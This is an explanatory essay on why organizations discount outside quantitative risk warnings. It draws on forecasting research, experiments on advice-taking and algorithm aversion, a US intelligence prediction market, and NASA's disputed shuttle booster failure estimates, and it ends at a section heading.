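# Why organizations dismiss quantitative warnings that contradict insider expertise

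## What an outside statistical warning is, and when ignoring one is a mistake

An outside statistical warning is a risk estimate that comes from people or models outside the unit making a decision and implies that the unit's plans are more dangerous than the unit believes. It may be a failure rate, an expected loss or a forecast. Its recipients are usually insiders, people whose authority on the question comes from working in the organization or unit that decides. Organizations in spaceflight, nuclear power, banking and public health have received such warnings and dismissed some of them. AI developers now receive them from outside testers.

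Ignoring a warning can be the right decision. Samuelson (2011) notes in *Why risk analysis fails* that in the 2008 financial crisis, some models were wrong, and managers ignored others that were right. The head of the risk-modeling group at the mortgage company Fannie Mae said that the chief executive believed market prices over the group's model until the company was $50 billion "underwater" in its pricing of mortgage risk. Judging such decisions requires a standard that managers could have applied at the time, before anyone knew which models were right.

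### Two ways to estimate a risk

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of evidence a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case at hand, and distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out. The simplest distributional information is the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of similar cases. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky later called reasoning from singular information the inside view and reasoning from distributional information the outside view.

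In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he led in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done from that stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. His own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's because he had never connected this history with the forecast. The team debated for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke, and bases his case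 for the outside view on general arguments.

Those grounds are partly arithmetic. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If twenty independent things could go wrong, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A planner who considers each risk separately finds nothing alarming. The planner also cannot list risks nobody has thought of, whereas the results of finished projects already include the effects of surprises, as *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) points out.

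Who makes an estimate is separate from how they make it. Fox was an insider who supplied a base rate. An outside engineer who takes one valve apart and calculates when it will crack is using the inside view, though the result may still be an outside warning. The meanings of the terms have also drifted. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on a site for the effective altruism movement, records several related senses and a 2021 proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo to drop both labels. The original contrast between the details of the case and the record of similar cases is the one that matters for warnings.

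### What insiders know

Insiders who hear a base rate often answer that their case is different. Kahneman and Tversky expected this, since knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, can make it hard to see that the statistics are relevant. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) found the same tendency in research on decision makers, who treat problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

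Project leaders can believe their project is unique even when close precedents exist. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects, who rated from one to ten how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. *The Uniqueness Trap*, also by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, took the 59 projects rated seven or more, searched 6,219 other projects for precedents, and found one for every project in the same organization or industry. One manager had given a ten to the first Czech installation of a standard warehouse software package that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places.

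Each extra point of perceived uniqueness was also associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. That result is weaker evidence than the search for precedents. The leaders rated the projects after they had ended, so a project may have seemed unique because it went badly. Perceived uniqueness was not significantly linked to delay or benefits, though only 38 projects had data on benefits.

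Still, insiders sometimes know facts that an outside model lacks. Samuelson recalls a contractor's good model of the price and supply of chromium. The model depended heavily on purchases under a few federal contracts. Anyone could look up past purchases, but the government kept future ones secret because they revealed plans for military aircraft. An official who knew those plans would have had good reason to overrule the model.

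Outsiders can also choose the wrong class of cases. Samuelson once reviewed a study of tanker spills whose researchers wanted three years of reports on every spill, however small, to estimate the distribution more precisely. He objected that small and large spills have different causes, so data on one might reveal little about the other. Models also become less accurate when circumstances change. Before 2008, a borrower who used most of the available credit was probably a careless spender. In the downturn, many such borrowers were small businesses drawing on their reserves, but credit-scoring models rated them as high risks too.

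New technology is harder to assess because it may have no obvious reference class. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), which argues for the outside view, concedes that precedents are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies and that the method may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing the percentages by which technologies exceeded their budgets, since these may be comparable even when the costs themselves may not be. In 2004 a Swedish official proposed a similar approach to estimating the cost risk of decommissioning nuclear plants, which no country had yet done as a program. The official suggested using the overruns on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum.

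Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that insiders' trained judgment deserves weight when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had enough chances to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. But expertise is usually uneven. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature and rain better than hail. An insider in a hazardous industry may likewise be excellent at the daily work but have no practice with a disaster that has seldom or never happened there. The insider's confidence doesn't reveal this gap, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, whatever its quality.

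Kahneman and Tversky's advice for combining the two views is to begin at the class average and move toward the case-based estimate only as far as such estimates have proved predictive. As a formula:

forecast = class average + r × (case-based estimate − class average)

The value of r runs from 0, when insiders' impressions have had no relation to outcomes, to 1, when they have predicted outcomes perfectly. If we take 8.5 years as the average for Fox's comparison teams and two years as the team's own estimate, an r of 0.2 gives a forecast of 7.2 years. The forecast would stay at two years only if r were 1. The next section covers experiments on how far people actually shift their estimates when they hear such a number.

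### A warning that is probably wrong

Many warnings concern a danger that is either there or not, and for these Bayes' rule does the combining. Suppose that 1% of an organization's plans hide a serious danger. An outside model produces a warning for 80% of the dangerous plans and for 10% of the safe ones. A warning of a danger that was not there is a false alarm. Out of 10,000 plans, the numbers come out like this:

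| | Danger real | No danger | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| No warning | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The chance of danger after a warning is 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%. An insider who answers "this is probably a false alarm" will be right more than nine times in ten.

Whether to act is another question, and American negligence law has a formula for it. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the loss, L. As Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) explain in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, a defendant who skipped a precaution may be liable if B was less than P × L. Let the loss be $100 million. Before the warning, a precaution that removes the danger is worth taking if it costs less than $1 million. After the warning the limit is about $7.5 million. For any precaution priced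 between those figures, a warning that is probably wrong ought to change the decision. (A precaution that removes half the danger is worth half as much, and an organization that the loss would destroy should pay more than the formula allows.)

The point is easier to accept over many decisions than over one. If each precaution costs $5 million, heeding all 1,070 warnings costs $5.35 billion. Ignoring them all leads to 80 losses of $100 million each, or $8 billion. Heeding them therefore saves $2.65 billion, even though 990 of the precautions prevent no loss. Kahneman and Lovallo observe that decision makers tend to isolate the current choice from later ones, and a manager who does that sees only a precaution that will probably be wasted.

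Suppose instead that the precaution costs $10 million. That is more than the expected loss of $7.5 million, so the manager should decline it. Ignoring the warning may still be a mistake, because the manager could first check whether it is true. Samuelson cites a suggestion by Douglas Hubbard, who has written on failures of risk management, that analysts should value new data by how much it would improve a decision. A perfectly reliable check would let the organization pay for the precaution only in the 7.5% of cases that need it, which would reduce the expected cost from $7.5 million to $0.75 million. The check is therefore worth up to about $6.7 million. A manager can safely do nothing only when the precaution and the check each cost more than they are worth.

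Insiders' knowledge belongs in the same calculation. If they have real evidence that plans like this one are dangerous only 0.1% of the time, the chance of danger after the warning falls to 0.8%, and so does the share of the loss worth spending to prevent it. Without that evidence, the chance is 7.5%, and a second, independent warning of the same quality raises it to 39%. A manager who dismisses each warning separately as probably false will miss this increase. In practice, nobody gives the manager any of these inputs, and insiders and outsiders argue mostly about what they are.

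### Which warnings people remember

Historians and official inquiries usually start from a disaster, so they see only the "Danger real" column of the table. If managers ignored every warning, an inquiry into the 100 resulting disasters would find an ignored warning in 80 of them. But the managers had faced all 1,070 warnings in the "Warning" row, of which 990 were false.

This selection problem affects some of the best-known claims about organizational failure. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, report that in the many man-made disasters they studied, they repeatedly found early warning signs that people had and did not act on. They add that people treat red flags as false alarms and so tolerate growing danger without knowing it. This may well be true of disasters, but studying disasters alone cannot show how often similar signs led to nothing, and Kaplan and Mikes themselves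 describe the accumulating evidence as "ambiguous and inconclusive". Heeded warnings are even harder to assess, because once a manager has taken a precaution and nothing has happened, an observer can seldom tell an averted disaster from a false alarm.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge those who made the decision. In a small study, Kamin and Rachlinski played 76 Stanford undergraduates a recorded dispute over whether a city should hire a winter operator for a drawbridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. The evidence included an engineer's memo on the danger and testimony from an official who attacked the engineer as overzealous. Of the students who heard this as a planning hearing, before any flood, 24% would have hired the operator. Of those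 who heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, 57% held that the city should have hired one. In half of the trials, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to consider how events might have gone differently, but this made no difference.

A bad outcome is some evidence about the risk that came before it, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for failing to treat it that way systematically. Suppose insiders put the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 per attempt and outsiders put it at 1 in 20. A failure on the first attempt is fifty times as likely if the outsiders are right, while a success is only about 5% more likely if the insiders are right. It would take 78 successes in a row to offset one failure, so a short run of successes is only weak evidence for the insiders' estimate.

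In each of the historical cases that follow, from the space shuttle to epidemic forecasting, outsiders recorded an estimate or finding before the outcome, and later documents show how insiders responded. Choosing cases this way favors disasters, because governments investigate them. Including some false alarms in public health and some organizations that acted on outside findings slightly reduces this bias. The cases from AI development are too recent for us to learn much from their outcomes. Cases chosen this way can show what reasons insiders gave and whether they checked the number before rejecting it, but not how often insiders who dismiss a number turn out to be right.

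## Experiments on how experts weigh formulas and outside advice

An insider who rejects an outside number assumes that their own judgment is more accurate. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades by giving experts and formulas the same forecasting problems. They have also measured how much people change their estimates after hearing someone else's.

### How formulas compare with experts

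In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas did better, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. Neither had a clear lead in the rest.

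*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that even a formula that gives every factor equal weight can beat experts' intuition, so a crude outside estimate isn't necessarily worse than a careful inside one.

But this result holds only under conditions that Recht (2025) sets out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. There must be only a few possible outcomes, a machine must be able to read the data, and people must judge the predictions only by their average performance. Under these conditions, the formula's advantage is largely arithmetic. Suppose that 10% of plans with the same recorded features fail, and that we score each forecast by its squared error. Forecasting 10% every time gives an average score of 0.090, the lowest possible for any fixed forecast, while forecasting 1% every time gives 0.098. An expert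 can beat the formula only by knowing something about individual plans that isn't in the records.

A lender with records on thousands of borrowers meets these conditions, but the operator of a few reactors, worried about an accident that has never happened, does not. For the reactor operator, the outside estimate also depends heavily on someone's judgment, and Meehl's result is little help in deciding whose judgment is better.

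### How far people move toward advice

Most experiments on advice follow the same steps. A participant estimates a quantity, sees an estimate from another person or a formula, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager puts the risk of an accident at 1%, hears 10% from an outside analyst and settles on 3%. The weight on the analyst's advice is (3 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 0.22. It would be 0 if the manager had ignored the analyst and 1 if the manager had adopted the analyst's figure. When the advice is a class average, the weight equals 1 − r in Kahneman and Tversky's formula from the previous section.

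This manager has tripled the estimate and may feel open-minded, but the change can still be too small to affect the decision. Suppose the accident would cost $100 million and a $5 million precaution would prevent it. At a risk of 3%, the precaution is worth only $3 million, so the manager still declines it. If the manager had averaged the two figures, the estimate would have been 5.5%, and the precaution would have been worth $5.5 million, more than it costs.

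Averaging is the usual benchmark in this research because two people's errors often partly cancel. If the true figure is 100 and they guess 80 and 110, their average of 95 is closer than either guess. Averaging gives advice a weight of 50%, but people generally give it less. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the typical weight at 30% to 35%. According to *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample opinions, this underweighting is the most consistent finding in the field.

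Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, argue that people discount advice because they know their own reasons for an opinion but not the adviser's. They also found that people form a view of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This puts anyone who warns of rare dangers at a disadvantage. The model in the previous section's example would soon look unreliable because 990 of its 1,070 warnings were false, even though heeding them all could save money.

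Some discounting of advice may be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that participants bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting advice too much can do serious harm. The adviser in a typical experiment is an anonymous earlier participant with nothing to gain, but an outside reviewer may have a product to sell or a reputation to make, and an insider has reason to consider that.

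### Power and confidence

Authority seems to make people discount advice more. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) begins with a survey of 208 people about to enter business school, most of them still working full-time. Coworkers gave participants who reported more power at work slightly lower ratings for considering other people's opinions. These participants also reported more confidence in their own judgment, which statistically accounted for part of the link between power and lower ratings.

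A survey can't establish that power was the cause, so See and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. All of them then saw estimates attributed to another person, which were actually the correct answers to the nearest dollar. The weight of advice was 0.19 in the high-power group, 0.28 in the low-power group and 0.26 in the control group. The high-power group was more confident, although its first estimates were no more accurate.

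The evidence that power harms accuracy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from a final experiment in which 126 students guessed university tuition fees and saw real guesses by earlier students, some accurate and some not. The high-power group's final guesses were off by an average of $10,015, against $8,748 for the low-power group, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). The students also only wrote about power for a few minutes, which is very different from holding it for years.

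### What happens after a formula makes a mistake

How people react to a formula's advice depends on whether they have seen it make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to use information from real MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some participants saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither.

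The model forecast better than the participants but still made errors. In the first study it missed by about 23 percentiles on average, against about 27 for participants who could compare its forecasts with their own. Participants who had seen the model's mistakes were less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the people least likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when participants ranked US states by airline traffic, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

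Algorithm aversion is the choice of human judgment over a formula that predicts better. It seems to arise because people judge a formula's errors more harshly than a person's. In all four studies that tested this, participants lost confidence in the formula after seeing how it performed, but they lost confidence in the human in only one of the four, even though the human made larger errors. Participants also tended to think that people were better than formulas at learning from mistakes and detecting exceptions, much as project leaders tend to think that their own project is an exception.

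The same researchers later reduced this aversion by letting people adjust a model's forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they told 288 participants that a model for predicting high-school students' test scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, and they used less than half of the allowed adjustment. The group that could adjust the forecasts was also more accurate than the group that could not. In a further study, the size of the allowed adjustment made no difference to how many people chose the model.

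An organization could apply this by letting insiders revise an outside risk estimate within limits. The limits matter because participants who could adjust by any amount did worse in the long run than those who could adjust only a little. For small risks, the limit would have to be proportional to the estimate, because an allowance of ten percentage points would let an insider reduce a 10% risk to zero.

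### Laypeople and professionals

People don't dislike formulas in general. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm weighted it at 0.45, and those who believed it came from other people weighted it at 0.30. Other researchers in the field, asked to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, expected the opposite. In another experiment, 88% of participants staked their bonus on an algorithm's estimate when the alternative was another participant's, and 66% did so when the alternative was their own.

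These results are consistent with algorithm aversion, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not yet seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people with no experience of the model also either preferred it or were about evenly divided. Even people who like algorithms give them too little weight. Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people. A participant's own guess could add almost nothing to that, so the best weight for the algorithm's estimate was about 100%, but participants gave it 34%.

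Logg and colleagues also gave four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. One question reused the photograph. For the others, participants estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals gave advice little weight whichever label it carried. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the public's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

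That last result is weak evidence that the professionals were wrong to discount the advice. Logg and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds the squared errors in the probabilities given to the event happening and to it not happening, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain. It gave sanctions a 12% chance, and they came on December 29, so it scored 1.55 on that question. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% to all three questions.

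One bad score also doesn't prove that 12% was a bad forecast. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large set of such forecasts can show which. Logg and colleagues' experiment does show that the professionals hardly changed their forecasts, whatever the source of the advice. Logg and colleagues cite a similar finding that attorneys gave less weight than law students did to advice on estimating a verdict.

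### Overruling a formula at work

If people who overrule a formula at work have information that it lacks, their exceptions should improve the results. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined this in a 2018 study of companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, but managers who did so more often than others made worse hires, as measured by how long the workers stayed.

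Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who used a risk score in bail decisions. Most judges did worse than the score when they overrode it. A small minority did better, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information that the score left out. A court that banned all overrides would lose these judges' knowledge, so it would do better to identify them.

A court can do that because each judge handles many cases and the results soon become known. A company whose executives overrule one estimate of a rare disaster has no comparable record, so it can't tell from results whether they resemble the skilled minority. Their confidence is also a poor guide to whether they do.

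### Learning the wrong lesson from a near miss

When results are rare, people may learn from near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in experiments that near misses often reassure people. Participants who knew that a danger had nearly caused a failure before were more willing to accept the risk than participants without that information. Participants also judged a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose project had succeeded.

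A near miss can be strong evidence of danger. In the earlier example, insiders put the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 and outsiders put it at 1 in 20. If near misses are ten times as common as failures, the chance of a near miss on any attempt is 1% by the insiders' estimate and 50% by the outsiders'. One near miss therefore favors the outsiders' estimate by fifty to one, as much as an actual failure would. Someone who records the attempt as a success instead counts it as slight evidence for the insiders. The ratio of ten is an assumption, and near misses would be much weaker evidence if their causes were unrelated to those of disasters. NASA's shuttle flights, which the next section covers, included near misses of this kind.

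### From individuals to organizations

The laboratory experiments test one person at a time, using a clearly labeled number and a small reward for accuracy. Participants don't have to delay a launch, cancel a profitable product or admit to a superior that a plan was dangerous. The experiments measure what people believe after hearing a number, but people in an organization can believe a warning and still not act on it.

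A number may also pass through several people before it reaches the one who decides. Suppose an analyst starts at 1%, hears 10% and reports 3%, giving the 10% figure a weight of about 0.22. If a manager who also starts at 1% gives the analyst's figure the same weight, the manager ends at about 1.4%. An organization could instead correct for individual discounting, for instance by making an independent office responsible for the estimate. Experiments on individuals can't show whether organizations compound the discounting or correct for it.

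Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, studied the US intelligence agencies. In 2010 the agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a contract's price estimated the event's probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which later proved more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. The agencies also sponsored a forecasting contest that used polls, which proved even more accurate than the market.

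Analysts hardly used the market or the polls. One interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market over its lifetime, and no interviewee knew of a report that had tried to use the polls. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the intelligence agencies as a whole, took charge of the market for a time, then returned it to the research agency that had helped develop it. That agency concluded that running a permanent system was not its job, and the funding ended in 2020.

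Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials and analysts who knew these programs and sorted their explanations into five groups:

| Explanation | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Few interviewees blamed the method's opacity, although a crowd forecast gives a number without reasons. Many more talked about careers and responsibilities. Analysts gained nothing by citing crowd forecasts, and no office was responsible for making them do so. The market gave junior and senior analysts an equal voice, which threatened people whose status depended on expertise. One interviewee suspected that mid-level officials feared having their errors recorded.

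Another said that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may be true of many choices, but the difference matters whenever a precaution becomes worth taking at a probability between those figures. An official who has not worked out that probability can't know whether the difference matters.

The percentages are rough, since the gap between 60% and 48% is three people and many interviewees had previous ties to forecasting projects. The researchers asked how to make new forecasting programs permanent and drew the explanations from the answers, so the explanations partly reflect what interviewees thought would help. Many wanted a senior official to champion the forecasts because they thought analysts would cite them if someone important asked to see them. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast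 and explain any disagreement with it. Some opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality.

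## NASA and the failure rate of the shuttle's boosters

The space shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. Two solid-fuel rocket boosters, built by Morton Thiokol, helped lift it for the first two minutes of each flight. On January 28, 1986, during the 25th shuttle flight, a joint in one of Challenger's boosters leaked hot gas. The vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Before the accident, NASA had several estimates of how often such boosters fail, and the highest was more than a thousand times the lowest.

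### The competing numbers

The physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the boosters' failure rate in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer responsible for protecting people on the ground from stray rockets, had studied earlier flights and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. That count included new designs on their first few flights, when engineers are still finding errors, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the time could reach 1 in 1,000. These rates are for a single rocket, and the shuttle used two, which roughly doubled the chance of a booster failure on each flight.

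NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle from any cause at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman's adjustments for maturity and care had lowered Ullian's failure rate by a factor of four, and management's figure was another 1,000 times lower.

Many people inside NASA disagreed with the managers too. Feynman gathered these estimates of the chance that the shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines would cause a failure:

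| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to managers whose figure was more than 300 times lower than their own. Feynman made a rough estimate from test records, which showed about 16 serious engine failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per flight, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

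Outside analysts studied the boosters because NASA planned to launch plutonium-powered spacecraft, and an accident could scatter the plutonium. Harry Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that one study found solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40. NASA made an "engineering judgment" to assume 1 in 1,000 instead, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that the study had collected failure data and then disregarded them with "no quantitative justification at all". Another study put the rate at around 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and estimated the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

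NASA also influenced the estimates it paid for. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that NASA gave analysts small budgets and little data, and required them to treat its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. The analysts therefore estimated the chance of losing the shuttle at around one in several thousand, which Paté-Cornell and Dillon consider far too low. A manager could have taken such an estimate for outside confirmation, although it largely reflected what NASA's own experts believed.

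A federal panel that assessed nuclear launches for the White House was harder to influence, though NASA had a representative on it. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reports that the panel's chairmen told a March 1986 hearing that they put the chance of booster failure at 1 in 1,000. Their analysts had used data from 1,903 solid-rocket launches. The Pentagon's member said the panel had raised the disagreement with NASA several times but "couldn't stretch the historical data" to NASA's 1 in 100,000. The two sides were still arguing when Challenger launched. Nobody had to settle the argument before that flight because the panel's job was to judge the danger from plutonium, and Challenger carried none.

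### Why NASA preferred engineering judgment

NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the same hearing that the historical rates didn't account for advances in rocket design or the extra safety margins in rockets that carry people. A 1985 NASA safety document had similarly claimed that on crewed flights "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Silveira called 1 in 100,000 a "design objective", which suggests that it was a target, and setting a target doesn't show that the rocket meets it.

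Silveira's objection was still reasonable, since older uncrewed rockets may be the wrong comparison for the shuttle. The shuttle's later record offers a rough test. Through the Challenger launch, NASA flew 50 boosters and one failed, which happens to match the rate for mature rockets. NASA then redesigned the joint and flew another 220 boosters without a failure. The chance of that would have been about 1% if the true failure rate had still been 1 in 50, and only 11% if it had been 1 in 100. The historical rate was probably too high for the redesigned boosters. Good engineering could beat that rate, as NASA had claimed, but the boosters that did so had a different joint from the one NASA was defending in 1985.

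NASA also had a bad experience with risk estimates during the Apollo program in the 1960s. Silveira recalled that the results of similar calculations were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". Jones reports that one analysis put the chance of success below 5%, and that NASA's administrator stopped the work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". NASA went on to land crews on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would be about one in ten million.

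Paté-Cornell and Dillon attribute the error to Apollo's analysts using a cautious failure rate for each subsystem instead of an average one. The caution compounds when the rates are combined. Suppose a spacecraft has 100 parts that must all work, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The spacecraft will work about 90% of the time, but an analyst who cautiously enters 1 in 100 for every part will calculate a 37% chance of success.

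Jones thinks Apollo did better than its estimated odds because its engineers were aware of the danger, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, and took more care. If so, the estimates were partly a warning that people heeded, but NASA couldn't easily distinguish that from a false alarm and concluded that the numbers were useless. "Statistics don't count for anything," said the head of Apollo reliability and safety. Although the Apollo estimates had discredited calculated probabilities at NASA, Paté-Cornell and Dillon note that a few years later people there were casually quoting failure rates of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, with little to justify them.

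Bell and Esch (1989), in *The Space Shuttle*, attribute NASA's approach to both politics and a traditional engineering culture. According to Jones, the shuttle had weak support in Congress, so NASA promised frequent, cheap flights to save the program. Engineers relied on safety factors and on a list of critical items, parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. They ranked each item by how bad its failure would be and whether it had a backup. The ranking left out probability, so it did little to help managers decide which of more than 2,000 items to fix first. A part with no backup may be less dangerous than several parts that back each other up, if those parts are unreliable and tend to fail together.

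### What 24 safe flights could show

By January 1986 NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one. If the chance of loss on each flight is p, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)²⁴:

| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The shuttle would probably have completed its first 24 flights without a loss even if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated. That record was only about 1.3 times as likely at management's figure of 1 in 100,000. By the usual 95% standard, it rules out only risks above about 12%. To support management's figure by the same standard, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. But the loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely at the engineers' figure as at management's.

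NASA later estimated a higher risk than any figure in the dispute. A news report quoted on collectSPACE, a website for space enthusiasts, describes an internal study that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. At those odds, the shuttle would have had only a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did, so either NASA was lucky or the study overestimated the early risk.

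Feynman accepted that no practical number of flights could confirm a risk as low as 1 in 100,000. But he argued that if the risk was much higher, the flights should have produced near failures, and they had.

### The damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of segments, with two rubber O-rings to seal each joint. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rings or had blown past the first ring and left soot behind it, which engineers called blow-by. The design did not allow for erosion or blow-by. In a lecture, Feynman (1987) recalled a page of NASA recommendations on the seals. In one item, NASA described the lack of a good backup seal as "most critical" and called for changes as soon as possible. In another, further down, it said that it was safe to keep flying. Feynman also learned that managers discussed the seals only at the reviews where they decided whether to fly.

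Officials claimed that the seals had a safety factor of three, because erosion on one flight had gone a third of the way through the ring's radius, while in a test the ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Engineers build in a safety factor so that the beam will not crack at all, so a crack of any depth means that the design has failed.

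NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data without an understanding of the physics. Some measurements were twice what the curve predicted, so scatter alone could turn a predicted erosion of one third into two thirds. The managers took reassurance from events that should have alarmed them, as participants did in the near-miss experiments. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later calculation showing that the near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher risk of failure.

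### The night before the launch

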